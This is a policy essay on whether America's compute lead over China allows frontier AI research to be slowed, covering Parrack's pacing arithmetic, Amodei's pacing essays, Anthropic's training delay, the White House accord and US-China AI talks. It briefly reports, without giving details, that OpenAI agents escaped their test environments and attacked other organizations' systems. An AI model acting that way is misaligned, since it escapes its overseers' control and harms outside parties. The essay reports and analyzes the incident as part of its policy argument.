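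Some people also worry that a longer lead would frighten China into trying harder. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers the possibility that chip self-sufficiency would rise from about fifth among China's national priorities to first. He finds this argument too clever, and notes that people who want a small lead in order to calm China can't also oppose safety rules on the grounds that they would shrink the lead. That shows his opponents are inconsistent, but not how China would react. Beijing's refusal of most H200s is better evidence for his side, because it suggests that self-sufficiency is already a very high priority.

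### The case for spending the lead

Parrack thinks the United States has a large enough lead to "pace" frontier AI research. By this he means deliberately running the research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that developers spend on it, while they continue to deploy AI. He thinks this is possible because the country's real advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, not a lead of a few months in research. An American developer could spend twice as much compute on research as its Chinese rival, keep pulling ahead, and put the rest of its compute into safety and security.

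He also doubts that pacing would slow progress much. During the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release then delayed the company by weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks, though a few bad months at one company are too little evidence to tell how many.

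Copying is a bigger problem for the plan. Suppose an American developer slowed to the speed of its Chinese rival's own research, which is 53 percent of its present speed by Parrack's figures. If the rival kept getting the other 47 percent of its progress by copying, it would close the average lag of seven months in:

7 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 15 months

Parrack warns that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take it by distilling models or stealing their weights, and he wants to use the time gained to improve security. Once China caught up, it would also have nothing left to copy and would have to continue at its own speed. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that slower progress by American developers would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

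Parrack considers three other ways the compute argument could fail. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. By Pilz and Khan's figures, China's top five developers together have 650,000 B300e, less than half of what the average top-five American developer has. To overtake a single American developer, China would also have to take chips from video recommendations, smaller companies and other uses. But an American developer that had cut its research to match one Chinese rival would fall behind a pooled effort until it sped up again.

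Export controls might also fail while the United States was going slowly. If China had imported three million H200s in 2026, its installed compute at the end of the year would be about 2.5 million B300e instead of 1.3 million, and the United States would still be ahead by about 6 to 1. One year of such imports would not erase the lead, but several might, because unrestricted sales could eliminate most of the American advantage in newly made chips. Any slowdown that relies on the compute gap needs a plan for speeding up if the controls lapse.

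The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. An American developer that fell three months behind could catch up in about 3.3 months, because at 1.9 times China's research speed it would gain 0.9 months on its rival every month. It would first have to notice that it was behind, which might be hard, since estimates of Kimi K3's lag in July ranged from one month to five. If AI systems were doing most of the research by then, even a short Chinese lead might grow too fast to recover from.

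Most safety rules would cost far less than pacing. Alexander's estimate covers requirements such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model can help attack infrastructure. He put the testing at about $25 million a year for one company, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6, or roughly a thousandth. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for staff, complexity and delay. He then added another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A tenfold lead in the size of the largest training run would shrink only slightly:

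10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

He equates a tenfold compute lead with one to two years. If progress follows the logarithm of compute, losing 2 percent of compute shortens that lead by less than 1 percent, or three to six days. Even if his estimate were off by a factor of ten, the compute lead would still be 8.3 to 1. But the estimate is little help in judging how much of the lead would be lost by holding models back for months, which some company leaders now propose.

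### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, according to IFP. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

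Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House objected.

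The American lead helped Amodei argue that slowing down was feasible, but neither of his reasons for slowing down was that the lead had become large enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's later answer on China: the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and can protect it with three bills on chip controls. This fits the view that a lead permits caution. But the lead had existed for years, and it took an accident and a burst of rapid progress for anyone leading these companies to propose using it.

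### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the delay and outlines a law to slow AI development. Amodei still rejected a full pause because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

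Postponing the run by six weeks probably delays dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the company can start the run in January with better methods than it had in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites a median estimate of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low.

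A waiting period would have more effect. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The AI Futures Project estimated what each would do if it lasted throughout the period of rapid AI progress:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
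|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland expects to need many years, which no plausible lead over China would provide, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Even Amodei's figure is longer than the current American lead, which he says is usually at most 6 to 12 months, but it is close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hoped for in May. Extending the lead and using it for safety can therefore be parts of the same plan,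 provided that someone eventually uses it that way.

Anthropic's caution did little harm to its share price, which rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors punish any delay. Some critics had expected less of the company. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, and that outside monitors have little power unless they are backed by government penalties.

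### Spending and federal policy

American investment has not slowed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. However, Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own public offering until it could make "confident safety decisions." Colossus 2 and the world's stock of AI chips have both kept growing.

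This spending is compatible with Parrack's kind of pacing, which limits research but lets companies buy chips to serve their customers. It probably makes pacing harder, though, because a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars has to earn the money back, and better models are the most obvious way to do that.

The government's main response to the safety failures was a voluntary one-page White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Seven weeks after the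 signing, his administration restricted Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. In practice, federal policy has extended the lead and left companies to decide whether to use any of it for safety.

Officials still cite China as a reason not to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the importance of staying ahead. The country had many times China's compute when they said this, so a large compute lead has not stopped officials from making the argument. They may have been thinking of the much smaller gap between models, and they may also have found China a convenient objection to rules they already disliked. Alexander suspects the same of industry leaders, who in his view talk up the race when it helps them avoid regulation and then sell China advanced technology.

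### Pressure from China and from other American companies

Amodei's own figures suggest that American rivals put more immediate pressure on a leading developer than Chinese ones do. He writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few" means three, a full six-week setback would use up a very different share of each lead:

Lead over the nearest American rival: 1.4 months ÷ 3 months ≈ 46%

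Lead over Chinese models: 1.4 months ÷ 6 to 12 months ≈ 12 to 23%

Extending the lead over China to 24 months would reduce the second figure to 6 percent but leave the first unchanged. This is the problem identified in the formal models of racing.

Amodei himself blames "commercial incentives" for the race to the bottom. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before its models attacked other organizations' computers. OpenAI's closest competitors were American, so a larger American lead over China probably would not have made its leaders listen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier."

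Chinese competition matters more for whether Washington will impose such rules. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. One of the main arguments against giving that support is that the United States could fall behind China. Amodei himself told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. A wider gap can't stop American companies from competing with one another, but it could make it easier to pass a law limiting how they compete. Congress had not passed one by early December.

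### Chinese reactions and the September summit

Commentators in Chinese state media read the American debate as a plan to contain China. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times republished by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes several. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fear-mongering" and confrontation.

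State media chose these experts, so their views reflect the official line more than Chinese opinion. But they have reason to be suspicious. Amodei's September essay presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and his plan for coordinating with China kept the export controls in place. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States was offering to slow down only as far as its lead allowed. Anthropic has since shown Ma to be partly wrong by delaying a model to its own disadvantage, although a delay worth 2 to 3 days may not persuade many people in Beijing.

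An account from Fudan University, in Shanghai, of one pause proposal is less hostile. It explains that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making AI much safer, and that a useful pause would need leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification. That is close to what Lifland and some other American advocates of a slowdown want.

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, from September 23 to 25, was a chance to begin work on such an agreement. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*,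 and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) report the same outcomes from the American side.

Both are commitments to talk, and neither government agreed to limit training, chips or the release of models, or to let the other inspect anything. An incident channel might still keep one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

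IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Trump seemed to want less. A week after Xi left, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).
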